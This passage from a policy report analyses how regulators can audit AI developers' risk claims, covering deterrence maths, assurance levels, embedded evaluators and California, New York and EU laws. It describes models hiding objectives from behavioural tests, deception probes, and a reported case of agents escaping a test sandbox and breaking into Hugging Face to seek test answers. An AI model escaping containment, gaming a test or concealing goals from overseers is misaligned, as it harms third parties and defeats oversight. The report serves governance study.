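where γ is the chance that the fault falls in a blind spot they all share, and q is the chance that one auditor misses it otherwise. If γ is 0.3 and q is 0.5, one auditor misses 65% of faults and five miss 32%. No number of auditors can bring this below 30%. These values are invented, and the formula has not been fitted to real audits, but it gives a regulator a reason to use different models or human reviewers.

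### False accusations

Audits can also flag true claims. Suppose this happens in 5% of audits of honest developers. With an audit rate of 40%, the regulator would wrongly accuse 1.4 of every 70 honest low-risk developers, and each would lose 100. This adds an average of 2 to the cost of an honest low-risk claim.

Such errors needn't remove the incentive to report truthfully. A developer with a low-risk model would falsely declare high risk only if its expected loss from reporting truthfully were more than 20. At the lowest audit rate that deters liars, a liar's expected loss is exactly 20, so an honest developer's is smaller as long as audits flag true claims less often than false ones. Audits that meet this condition can still be unfair. If 5 of 50 claims are false and the regulator checks all of them with d at 0.5, it will on average expose 2.5 false claims and wrongly flag 2.25 true ones,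 so nearly half of its accusations will be wrong.

The regulator could have a second team repeat the test before it punishes anyone. If the teams' errors were independent, false accusations would fall from 2.25 to about 0.1, but the number of liars exposed would also fall, from 2.5 to 1.25. A second check that used deeper access would miss fewer liars. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend that auditors whose performance has been measured publish their rate of false flags along with what they can detect. Tests on models with and without planted faults could measure both.

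### How many claims to check

Deterrence determines the chance of an audit that each developer must expect. A regulator that wants to find out whether anyone is lying has to ask how many claims to sample. If 5 of 50 claims are false and it picks claims at random, its chances are these:

| Claims checked | Chance of reaching at least one false claim | Chance of exposing one when d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
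| 5 | 42% | 23% |
| 10 | 69% | 42% |
| 20 | 93% | 68% |
| 50 | 100% | 97% |

The regulator would have to check 22 claims with perfect audits, or 45 with audits that miss half of all false claims, to be 95% sure of exposing at least one false claim. When each check costs millions, improving the audits may be cheaper than doing more of them.

The table is also based on the assumption that one audit's failure doesn't make another more likely. If a company uses one flawed test to support ten claims, an auditor who trusts the test will miss the flaw ten times. The regulator would do better to spread its sample across companies and testing methods.

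### Levels of assurance

The chance of detection also depends on whether a false claim is a mistake or a lie. This is the main difference between Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance:

| Level | Estimated cost | What auditors could find | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $300,000–600,000 | Dangers that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any deliberate concealment |
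| 2 | $1 million or more | Negligence and selective reporting of good results | Long-running concealment and problems outside the sample |
| 3 | Several million a year | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Highly sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4 | Several million a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

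At level 1, auditors use the model remotely, see a few internal documents and largely take the company's word for the rest. At level 2, they examine logs, interview staff, repeat some of the company's tests and confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. At level 3, they would be able to inspect every system and decision, and level 4 would add unannounced visits and tamper-proof records from the computing hardware.

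Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the leading developers. Both levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. For a deliberate lie, d at level 1 might be well below 0.2, and if so, the regulator could audit every developer and still not deter such lies. Level 2 is better than level 1 at catching half-truths, such as publishing only the best of nine test runs. Levels 3 and 4 are designed to catch deliberate lies, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that even heavy investment might not make them possible before 2027.

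### What tests of behaviour can't show

Some claims may be impossible to verify by testing a model's behaviour. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that these include claims that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive its overseers. A model that hides an objective during testing gives the same answers as one that never had it, so good test results don't show which kind of model was tested. Seth and Sankarapu call assurance fragile when the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the claim is true.

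The paper reviews 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, and compares the access each one's evidence would require with the access outside evaluators could routinely get in 2024 and 2025. It calls the shortfall the *audit gap* and finds one in each of the seven cases it examines most closely. California's SB 53 gets the worst rating. The ratings depend on the paper's judgement of what each law presumes, and some evaluators have since gained much deeper access.

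Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests can show that a capability is present and can put bounds on bias. For hidden objectives, they want evidence from inside the model, such as linear probes, which are simple statistical tests of a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. But an auditor needs access to the model's internals to use probes, and a probe that works on the deception researchers staged may miss other kinds. Seth and Sankarapu say such methods aren't yet mature enough to provide the evidence about hidden objectives that behavioural tests can't.

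Penalties won't close this gap either, because a developer may not know whether its own model has a hidden objective. A law could instead require claims that an auditor can verify, such as that three outside teams spent six weeks trying to make the model sabotage its monitoring and failed. That claim is weaker than a promise that the model will never sabotage its monitoring.

### Working inside the company

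Outside evaluators have mostly tested models through a remote connection. An *embedded assessment* gives them roughly an employee's access to the developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. Bank inspectors work in a similar way. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators on site can examine live systems, follow up on surprises and handle material too sensitive to leave the building. The developer must give up staff time and risk exposing its secrets.

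The first attempts at checking were small. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a way to take unresolved concerns to the developer's board.

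Larger arrangements followed in the autumn of 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't block what they publish, though it can remove information in narrow categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. The researchers still can't see some information, including customer data and details of how the models are built, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026).

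On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations. One of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to test four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, from the newsletter thezvi, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

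A security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* objects that six people can't audit a frontier laboratory and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The objection is fair if the aim is to vouch for the whole company, but weaker for a short list of claims, since Apollo's team will have 24 person-months to check four. A more serious limit is that developers volunteer for these assessments and negotiate the terms, so a developer with something to hide can offer less. If most leading developers accept embedded evaluators, the regulator can at least use a refusal to decide which developer to examine.

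### Who should do the auditing?

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares auditing in nine high-risk settings, mostly in the United States. Public bodies did more of the auditing where information was sensitive, checks were costly, risks were uncertain and outsiders could be harmed. For instance, they take part in every stage of aircraft certification, while private auditors collect and judge the evidence on radio equipment. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take a direct part in the most critical tests of AI models, especially those that need access to a model's internals. Private firms could audit governance and security and run simpler tests under public supervision. A large jurisdiction might need hundreds of government staff. The study shows who audits in each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it.

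The usual objection to government auditors is that they can't keep up. Hadfield and Clark (2026) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that legislatures and agencies struggle to turn their goals into technical requirements fast enough. They propose that governments set the required outcomes and license private regulators, whose services developers would have to buy. Competition would then reward regulators that invent better ways of checking. Clark works for Anthropic, which these regulators would oversee.

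AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that in current versions of this idea, some of them already in bills or laws, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. This gives verifiers that want repeat business a reason to be lenient. Licensing helps only if the government can tell which verifiers are lenient, which takes some of the expertise it wanted the verifiers to provide.

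Gujarat's factory auditors had the same conflict of interest, and so does an auditor that an AI developer hires outside a licensing scheme. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to be an embedded evaluator, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties.

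Auditors also depend on employees who are willing to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. One of the two says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

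AI Frontiers instead proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they misjudge a developer. But insurers risk only the losses they would have to pay. An insurer whose policy has a low limit, like a start-up that can't pay for a large accident, would spend too little on finding out whether the model was dangerous. Insurers are therefore better suited to frequent, moderate harms than to catastrophes, if they are willing to cover AI at all.

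Private auditors need a reason to do the job well. In *Both eyes open*, Bova and colleagues (2024) model auditors that choose whether to invest in good methods when the government can't observe the quality of their audits. In their model, a careful auditor earns 1 unit less than a careless one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none. Companies can see which kind of auditor they face, and in the cases of most interest they behave safely only under a careful one.

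A bounty for each unsafe company caught, like the bonus for each lie caught discussed earlier, pays nothing once companies behave, so auditors stop investing and companies become unsafe again. Bova and colleagues instead propose paying every auditor in advance and taking the money back from any that miss unsafe conduct. With a payment of 1.2, a careful auditor comes out 0.2 ahead, while a careless one ends with nothing after returning the payment. In simulations, many auditors then became careful. Under uncertainty, the scheme also balanced safety against needless restriction better than direct government regulation did.

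The scheme depends on the government discovering what auditors missed. If it discovers only half of missed violations, a careless auditor keeps half of its payments on average, and the payment has to exceed 2 before care is worthwhile. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to exceed 10. The government might never discover a dangerous capability that nobody has misused yet, so it would have to repeat some of the audits itself. Bova and colleagues also find that the incentives work less well with about ten AI companies than with 50, and fewer than ten companies are at the frontier of AI.

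## What do AI laws make developers declare, and how are investigations chosen?

The running example combines a compulsory declaration of risk, audits of a share of the low-risk claims, and a large penalty for lying. California, New York and the European Union have each enacted some of these parts, but none has all three.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) contains the final wording of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. In the table, a "framework" is a company's published plan for managing catastrophic risk.

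| | California | New York | EU (general-purpose models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers declare | A framework, a report on each new model, quarterly summaries on internal use, incidents | The same, plus a registration of the company | That a model has passed a computing threshold, technical documentation, incidents |
| To whom | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | The public and the Department of Financial Services | The European Commission |
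| What can start an investigation | Incident reports, tips from employees or the public | The same, plus risk summaries passed to the Attorney General | Poor answers to a request for information, an alert from the Commission's scientific panel, a complaint from a company that builds on the model |
| Maximum fine for a false statement | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

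### California's reports and promises

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

The law requires developers to make declarations about catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

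In its report on each new model, a large developer summarizes its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. This is the closest it comes to declaring whether the model is high-risk, which no form requires. A typical result would be that the model did not cross the company's threshold for a risk such as biological weapons. But the company sets that threshold itself in its framework, so it can reassure the state by lying about a result or by setting a threshold that few models would reach. The Act's ban on false statements covers only the lie. Loose thresholds are easy to find, though, because the frameworks are public and a regulator can compare them without auditing anyone.

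The framework also affects how much a developer gains by lying. SB 53 requires each large developer to comply with its own framework, but doesn't prescribe safeguards for a dangerous model. A company that has promised $20 million of safeguards saves that amount by denying that its model is dangerous, while one that has promised $5 million saves only $5 million. The companies with the strictest promises therefore need the most auditing, and a regulator that measured success by the number of broken promises would favour companies that promise little.

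California's ban covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the company manages it. For large developers, it also covers statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. This exemption should protect a developer whose competent test gave the wrong answer, but it might not protect one that sincerely believed its model was harmless and never tested it, since a court could find that belief unreasonable. California's rule therefore falls between two of those compared earlier, one that punishes only deliberate lies and one that punishes every false claim.

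SB 53 lets developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator could compare the two versions, but the law gives no agency a routine power to inspect the originals or test a model.

### New York registers companies, and Illinois audits them

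The RAISE Act copies much of SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the good-faith exemption. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. Developers in both states may propose a different timetable for their quarterly summaries, but in New York the office that runs the scheme must agree to it. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the summaries are due within 30 days of the end of each quarter.

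The main addition is registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years or when the details change. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but not its models. The fine for failing to file or failing to correct false information is $1,000 a day.

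The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened its registration portal and may act against companies that don't register, though a spokesperson wouldn't say how. A new research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' frameworks. Registered developers share the cost of running the scheme. Their contributions resemble the earmarked audit budget discussed earlier, but the statute doesn't require any audits.

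New York's office can write further rules, and the Act expressly mentions additional reporting requirements. The office could probably ask developers for a short declaration about each model, with a yes or no for every kind of catastrophic risk. It would then have a set of comparable claims to sample from, which narrative summaries don't provide.

Illinois' SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers describes its requirements as similar to California's, with the addition of independent audits of safety compliance, which become annual from 2028. Since every covered developer will then be audited every year, deterrence will depend on how many false claims the auditors catch and what happens to the companies that made them. A compliance audit can show whether staff ran the tests that company policy calls for, but it may reveal much less about whether those tests were any good.

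Two California bills from 2025 dealt with auditors. As introduced, AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would let people report misconduct by them. SB 813 would have the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits. That protection reduces what a developer stands to lose if its model does harm, so SB 813 would weaken deterrence if certifiers often missed false claims.

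### The EU's two ways of claiming low risk

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It may argue in the same notification that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model keeps its status and the developer keeps the duties that come with it. The developer can ask for a reassessment, but no sooner than six months after a formal designation.

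This procedure works like an audit rule that checks every low-risk claim, since a developer can't escape the duties until the Commission has considered its case. The Commission can read every submission because few models are above the threshold. It is less certain that the Commission can tell a good argument from a bad one, because the developer supplies the evidence. If a developer doesn't notify the Commission at all, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative, but only if it knows that the model exists.

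A different procedure applies to AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring. The Act normally treats these as high-risk, but a provider can conclude that its own system is not, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. This procedure is the closest real counterpart to the low-risk claim in the running example, because the provider classifies its own system and nobody has to approve the classification.

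If a national authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider has misclassified a system, it must evaluate the system. It can then make the provider comply with the high-risk rules, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid them. The authority may also carry out checks of its own. The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no record yet of how often providers misclassify systems or how often authorities check.

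The Commission usually starts by writing to the developer of a general-purpose model. It can require the developer to supply documents and answer questions, and it sent its first binding requests in August 2026. If the answers aren't enough to judge compliance, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and the evaluation may include access to source code. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after its scientific panel raises an alert.

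A request for information costs far less than an audit and can make later audits more productive. If a developer has published a vague assurance, the Commission might ask how many attempts its testers made, what tools they used, and how often they succeeded. The developer's answers would be precise, and it could face the maximum fine in the table if any were incorrect, incomplete or misleading, whether on purpose or through negligence. After such a request, a developer that said nothing about a test can no longer pass as one that never ran it.

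Developers can also choose how the Commission will supervise them by deciding whether to sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out ways to comply with the rules on general-purpose models. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories keep to the Code. Companies that don't sign must show in another way that they comply, and they may receive more requests for information and access.

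Choosing whether to sign the Code resembles choosing from a menu of regulatory terms, but signing may reveal little about a company's risk. A company that plans to break the Code could sign it to get fewer questions. The Commission should therefore ask signatories detailed questions too, at least about the claims that save them the most money. It can also look more closely at companies that refuse to sign, though some may refuse because they dislike the Code's terms.

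### Who gets investigated

None of these laws sets a probability that a given claim will be audited. In California and New York, investigations mostly start after something has gone wrong or someone has complained. California's Office of Emergency Services must review every incident report developers file, but the Act doesn't require anyone to review the reports on new models or the quarterly summaries. New York's office must also review incident reports, and it must consider passing those reports and risk summaries to the Attorney General.

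The law thus requires officials to scrutinize developers' admissions of problems but lets them decide whether to scrutinize assurances that all is well. This can reward concealment, as the experiments on language models suggested. Suppose an investigation costs a developer $5 million, and hiding a reportable incident leads to the same investigation plus a $1 million fine if the state finds out. Hiding the incident is then cheaper on average unless the chance of discovery is at least 5/6, or about 83%.

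For many incidents the chance is that high, because California and New York count most events only if they cause death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke the deception. People outside the company may never hear of such an incident.

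Employees might report it. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But late amendments removed contractors from the protection against retaliation, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and some outside testers may be contractors.

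Kwon and Casper point out that the RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. New York's Attorney General has nevertheless issued an industry-wide alert inviting people who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies to complain through a confidential portal, according to Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push*. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that in November 2026 she created a unit to lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise to other investigations. The unit was still looking for lawyers that month.

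Tips are useful because they depend on what employees know rather than on what the company files. But a false statement is more likely to produce a tip if a whole safety team can recognize it than if only two executives know about it, and a company where staff fear dismissal will produce fewer tips. A regulator that investigated only after tips would therefore find more problems at open companies than at secretive ones, even if the open companies were safer.

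### Models that nobody declares

A regulator that picks its audits from developers' claims will miss a model that no claim mentions. Kwon and Casper examine how this can happen when a company keeps a model for its own use, for instance to write code or run experiments.

California and New York define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model used only internally doesn't trigger the public report on new models. The quarterly summaries partly fill this gap. Both states also require frameworks to explain how the company reviews its assessments before using a model "extensively" internally, but neither law defines that word. A developer could describe months of internal use as continued research.

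A system can also change after it is assessed. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it every day in February and connects it to new tools. Each change is too small to count as substantial under the company's own criteria. By March the system may be able to do much more than the assessment found, yet the company has broken no rule by leaving its disclosures unchanged. A company can also turn one assessed model into several versions for different teams and train each version separately.

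The EU AI Act covers internal models indirectly, and the limits of that coverage remain untested. The Act applies to AI systems that a company puts into service for its own use, and one of its explanatory recitals treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as if the company had placed it on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that most internal models in real use would be covered, because companies usually connect them to tools and data. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they think this exemption shouldn't extend to systems that speed up commercial development.

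Even where the EU rules apply, the Commission may learn little about an internal model. Under the Code of Practice, developers must give it a detailed report on a model's capabilities when they place the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper find that the main document the Commission receives is a high-level description of the company's safety processes. The Commission can ask for more, but only if it knows which model to ask about.

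The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand code, training data and even model weights from any covered developer. But the Department can't request anything from a company it doesn't know is covered, and the bill's ban on deploying a model without complying applies only when the model leaves the developer's custody.

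The revenue test leaves another gap in the state laws. A company that sells nothing because it keeps its best model to itself may have less than $500 million in revenue, unless an affiliate brings in more. California would then not require it to produce a framework, quarterly summaries or a public report. It would still have to report serious incidents and avoid false statements, but the Act's fines apply only to large developers, as do New York's fines for false statements. According to a comparison published by Mondaq, an earlier version of New York's law covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. Such a company would be much more likely to meet that test.

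New York will know from registration which companies to watch, but not which models they are running. A better starting point would be an inventory of every model above the computing threshold, including internal ones, from which the regulator could choose what to audit. Developers could falsify the inventory too. Cloud companies' records could expose some omissions, but not those of a developer that owned its data centres. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions in the state's Act every year and consider whether outsiders can verify which companies and models they cover.

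### Real penalties in the deterrence condition

If a developer gains G = 20 by lying, the chance of an audit must be at least 20 / (20 + F) to deter the lie, where F is the penalty. The following table replaces the invented penalty of 80 with the maximum penalties set by law. It treats a euro as a dollar and assumes, for now, that audits always find the truth and that a developer caught lying must also install the safeguards.

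| Maximum fine, F (millions) | Where it applies | Share of low-risk claims to audit | Audits per 100 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | California; New York, first violation | 95% | 67 |
| 3 | New York, later violations | 87% | 61 |
| 10 | California's bill before late amendments | 67% | 47 |
| 15 | EU, turnover up to €500 million | 57% | 40 |
| 80 | Running example | 20% | 14 |
| 300 | EU, turnover of €10 billion | 6% | 4 |

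If an audit costs $2 million, deterring lies would cost California $133 million per 100 developers, compared with about $9 million for an EU regulator facing companies with a turnover of 10 billion. The California State Assembly analysis lists several changes, including the cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the addition of the good-faith exemption. On these figures, the penalty cut alone means California would need 20 more audits per 100 developers to deter lies, at a cost of $40 million.

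Some of the difference comes from the EU scaling its fines with turnover. A European fine reaches the 80 used in the running example when a company's turnover is about 2.7 billion euros, and it keeps growing above that. A fixed cap is the same for a company with $600 million in revenue as for one with $60 billion. It deters the larger company less, since that company probably gains more by avoiding a delay. If honesty cost a developer $1 billion, the regulator would have to audit 77% of low-risk claims even with a fine of $300 million.

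Imperfect audits make low caps even less effective. With F at 1, audits that miss more than one lie in 20 can't deter lying, even if the state audits everyone. With F at 15, audits need to catch at least 57% of lies. With F at 300, audits that catch 42% of lies, the best result of the AI agents mentioned earlier, would deter lying if the regulator checked 15% of claims.

The American laws may also not satisfy the assumption that a developer caught lying has to install the safeguards. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty when a company makes a false statement. The company would still have a duty to follow its own framework, but if it paid the fine and changed nothing, it would lose 1 and keep the 20, so no audit rate could deter it. The Commission, by contrast, can require a developer to reduce the risk, restrict access to its model or withdraw it from the market.

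A low fine also gives developers little reason to find out how dangerous their models are. Suppose again that a test costs 1 and that 30% of untested models are high-risk, so testing and reporting honestly costs 7 on average. Even if the state audits every claim, a developer that claims low risk without testing can expect to lose at most 6.3 with a fine of 1, or 6.9 with a fine of 3. Under California's cap, the developer therefore does better not to test. If its framework had promised the test, skipping it would be a separate violation with a fine of up to 1 more, whatever the model's risk. The expected loss with every claim audited would then rise to as much as 7.3, and the state would have to audit about 96% of claims to make testing worthwhile.

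Prosecutors might multiply the fines in other ways. SB 53 caps the fine per violation but doesn't specify how to count violations, so a company that repeated a false statement in its report and in four quarterly summaries might have committed five violations. That would lower the required audit rate from 95% to 80%. A statement published on a website could also violate the law in more than one state. However, California would need 80 violations, each fined at the maximum, to match the running example. Courts might well impose smaller fines, because both states tie the amount to the severity of the violation.

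### Other costs of getting caught

The deterrence condition leaves out what customers, investors and courts might do to a company after the state exposes it. If these losses come to L, the condition becomes

p × (G + F + L) ≥ G.

With California's fine of $1 million, L would have to be $79 million to bring the necessary audit rate down to 20%. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.8% of one year's sales. Exposure could plausibly cost that much if business customers moved to a rival, in which case nearly all the deterrence would come from the threat to the company's reputation rather than from the statutory fine. This threat would be weaker for a company that sells nothing yet, because it has no customers to lose. A reputation also suffers only if people hear about the lie. A successful lawsuit would be public, but California and New York keep the quarterly summaries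 on internal use confidential, so customers might never learn that one was false.

Other laws also add to L, since neither state's Act is meant to replace existing duties. The Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) notes that state attorneys general have generally relied on broad consumer-protection laws when suing AI companies, including over chatbots' conversations with users. Such laws may cover a misleading safety claim even when the frontier laws don't. People harmed by a model might also use a false statement as evidence in an ordinary lawsuit, although the RAISE Act doesn't let private parties sue over a violation. These liabilities are hard to put into the formula because they depend on whether someone is harmed and can trace the harm to the model, and whether the company can pay.

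Voluntary promises rely entirely on these indirect penalties. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no statutory fine for a company that breaks it, so F is zero and only the loss of reputation deters a breach. A company that falsely told customers it was keeping to the accord might still face a consumer-protection suit, but one that quietly stopped complying would risk little unless an outsider was checking.

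Insider tips help meet the condition by raising the chance that a lie is exposed. If half of all lies led to a tip, and the state investigated every tip successfully, it would still have to audit 90% of the low-risk claims that drew no tip under California's cap. With the penalty of 80, tips alone would be enough.

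## How accurate and complete have AI developers' claims been?

No regulator appears to have published a random audit of AI developers' claims, so the evidence on their accuracy comes from cases that surfaced in other ways. In these cases, some companies made claims that were untrue from the start, and some have been accused of breaking a promise. Others disclosed a problem late or left out details that an outsider would need to judge it.

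### Exaggerated usefulness

The clearest false claim was about a product that anyone could test, Workado's detector for AI-written text. Workado claimed the detector was more than 98% accurate "across all types of text" from programs such as ChatGPT, according to the Federal Register (2025). In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, alleged that its accuracy was 53% on general-purpose content, little better than chance. The FTC says the lower figure came from independent testing, but doesn't explain what first led it to investigate Workado. It also alleges that the company had trained the underlying model to classify only academic writing.

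Workado settled, and the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit dates the final order to August 28, 2025. The company may now advertise an accuracy figure only if it has reliable evidence at the time, and it must keep that evidence. This resembles the rule discussed earlier that punishes any untested claim. But the FTC's summary mentions no fine for the original claim. Workado risks a penalty of up to $53,088 per violation only if it breaks the order. A company that expects such lenient treatment the first time has little to lose by exaggerating.

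The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices what companies tell investors. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a total of $400,000 to settle charges that they had overstated their use of AI. In April 2025 the SEC charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI was completing purchases when contractors were making them by hand.

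All these companies allegedly exaggerated how useful or advanced their technology was, as one would expect of claims made to customers or investors. The cases provide no evidence on whether frontier developers understate dangers to regulators. Few outsiders can test an unreleased model the way a buyer can test a text detector.

### A disputed promise

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its published safety plan. In an early allegation under SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that this rating also triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. OpenAI had apparently released the model without those safeguards, which could breach both SB 53 and its own framework.

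*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the disputed safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

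A court could interpret the framework by reading it, but determining whether the model had long-range autonomy would take a difficult audit. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. Its safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), describes "improved long-horizon autonomy" in simulated cyberattacks. An improvement may still fall short of the threshold that triggers the safeguards, so this description could be consistent with a finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy. But an auditor would want to know where OpenAI set that threshold and whether it did so before seeing the results.

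California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no finding or penalty appears to have followed. The allegation remains unproven.

The case nevertheless exposes a weakness in the simplest audit rule. In the running example, the regulator never checks high-risk declarations because each one commits the developer to $20 million of safeguards. OpenAI gave its model the higher rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, and the dispute was over which safeguards that rating required. If a developer can declare high risk and then interpret its framework so that the safeguards cost only $5 million, it saves $15 million. The regulator therefore has to check that the safeguards are in place, even when it has no reason to doubt the declaration. The first step can be cheap, since the Midas Project built its case largely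 from documents OpenAI had published.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims to have found a consistent pattern of companies not keeping commitments that conflict with a release. The group looks for violations, so its record can't show how often companies keep their commitments.

### Assurances about testing

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be confined to a test environment broke into Hugging Face. KQED reports that they used an unknown flaw to spread through OpenAI's research network and eventually found a computer connected to the internet. According to OpenAI, the agents reasoned that Hugging Face might be storing the answers to their test.

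California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising robust monitoring and secure test environments, and that it ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the attack, that its agents had escaped. A letter from several state attorneys general, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), more narrowly accuses OpenAI of never confirming that its "isolated" environment was isolated. If that is right, OpenAI may have believed its own assurance, but it had not verified it.

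OpenAI's spokesperson objected that California seemed to be targeting one company for a problem all the leading laboratories have found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws but not SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the incident fell outside the state's disclosure and enforcement rules for AI.

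Some critics also think OpenAI understated what the models could do. Fortune (2026) quotes Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, who both thought the models involved had reached "Critical", the highest cyber level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework calls for certain safeguards before development can continue. They treated the incident itself as a capability test, arguing that a low score on an earlier test counts for less if agents can hack a real company unaided.

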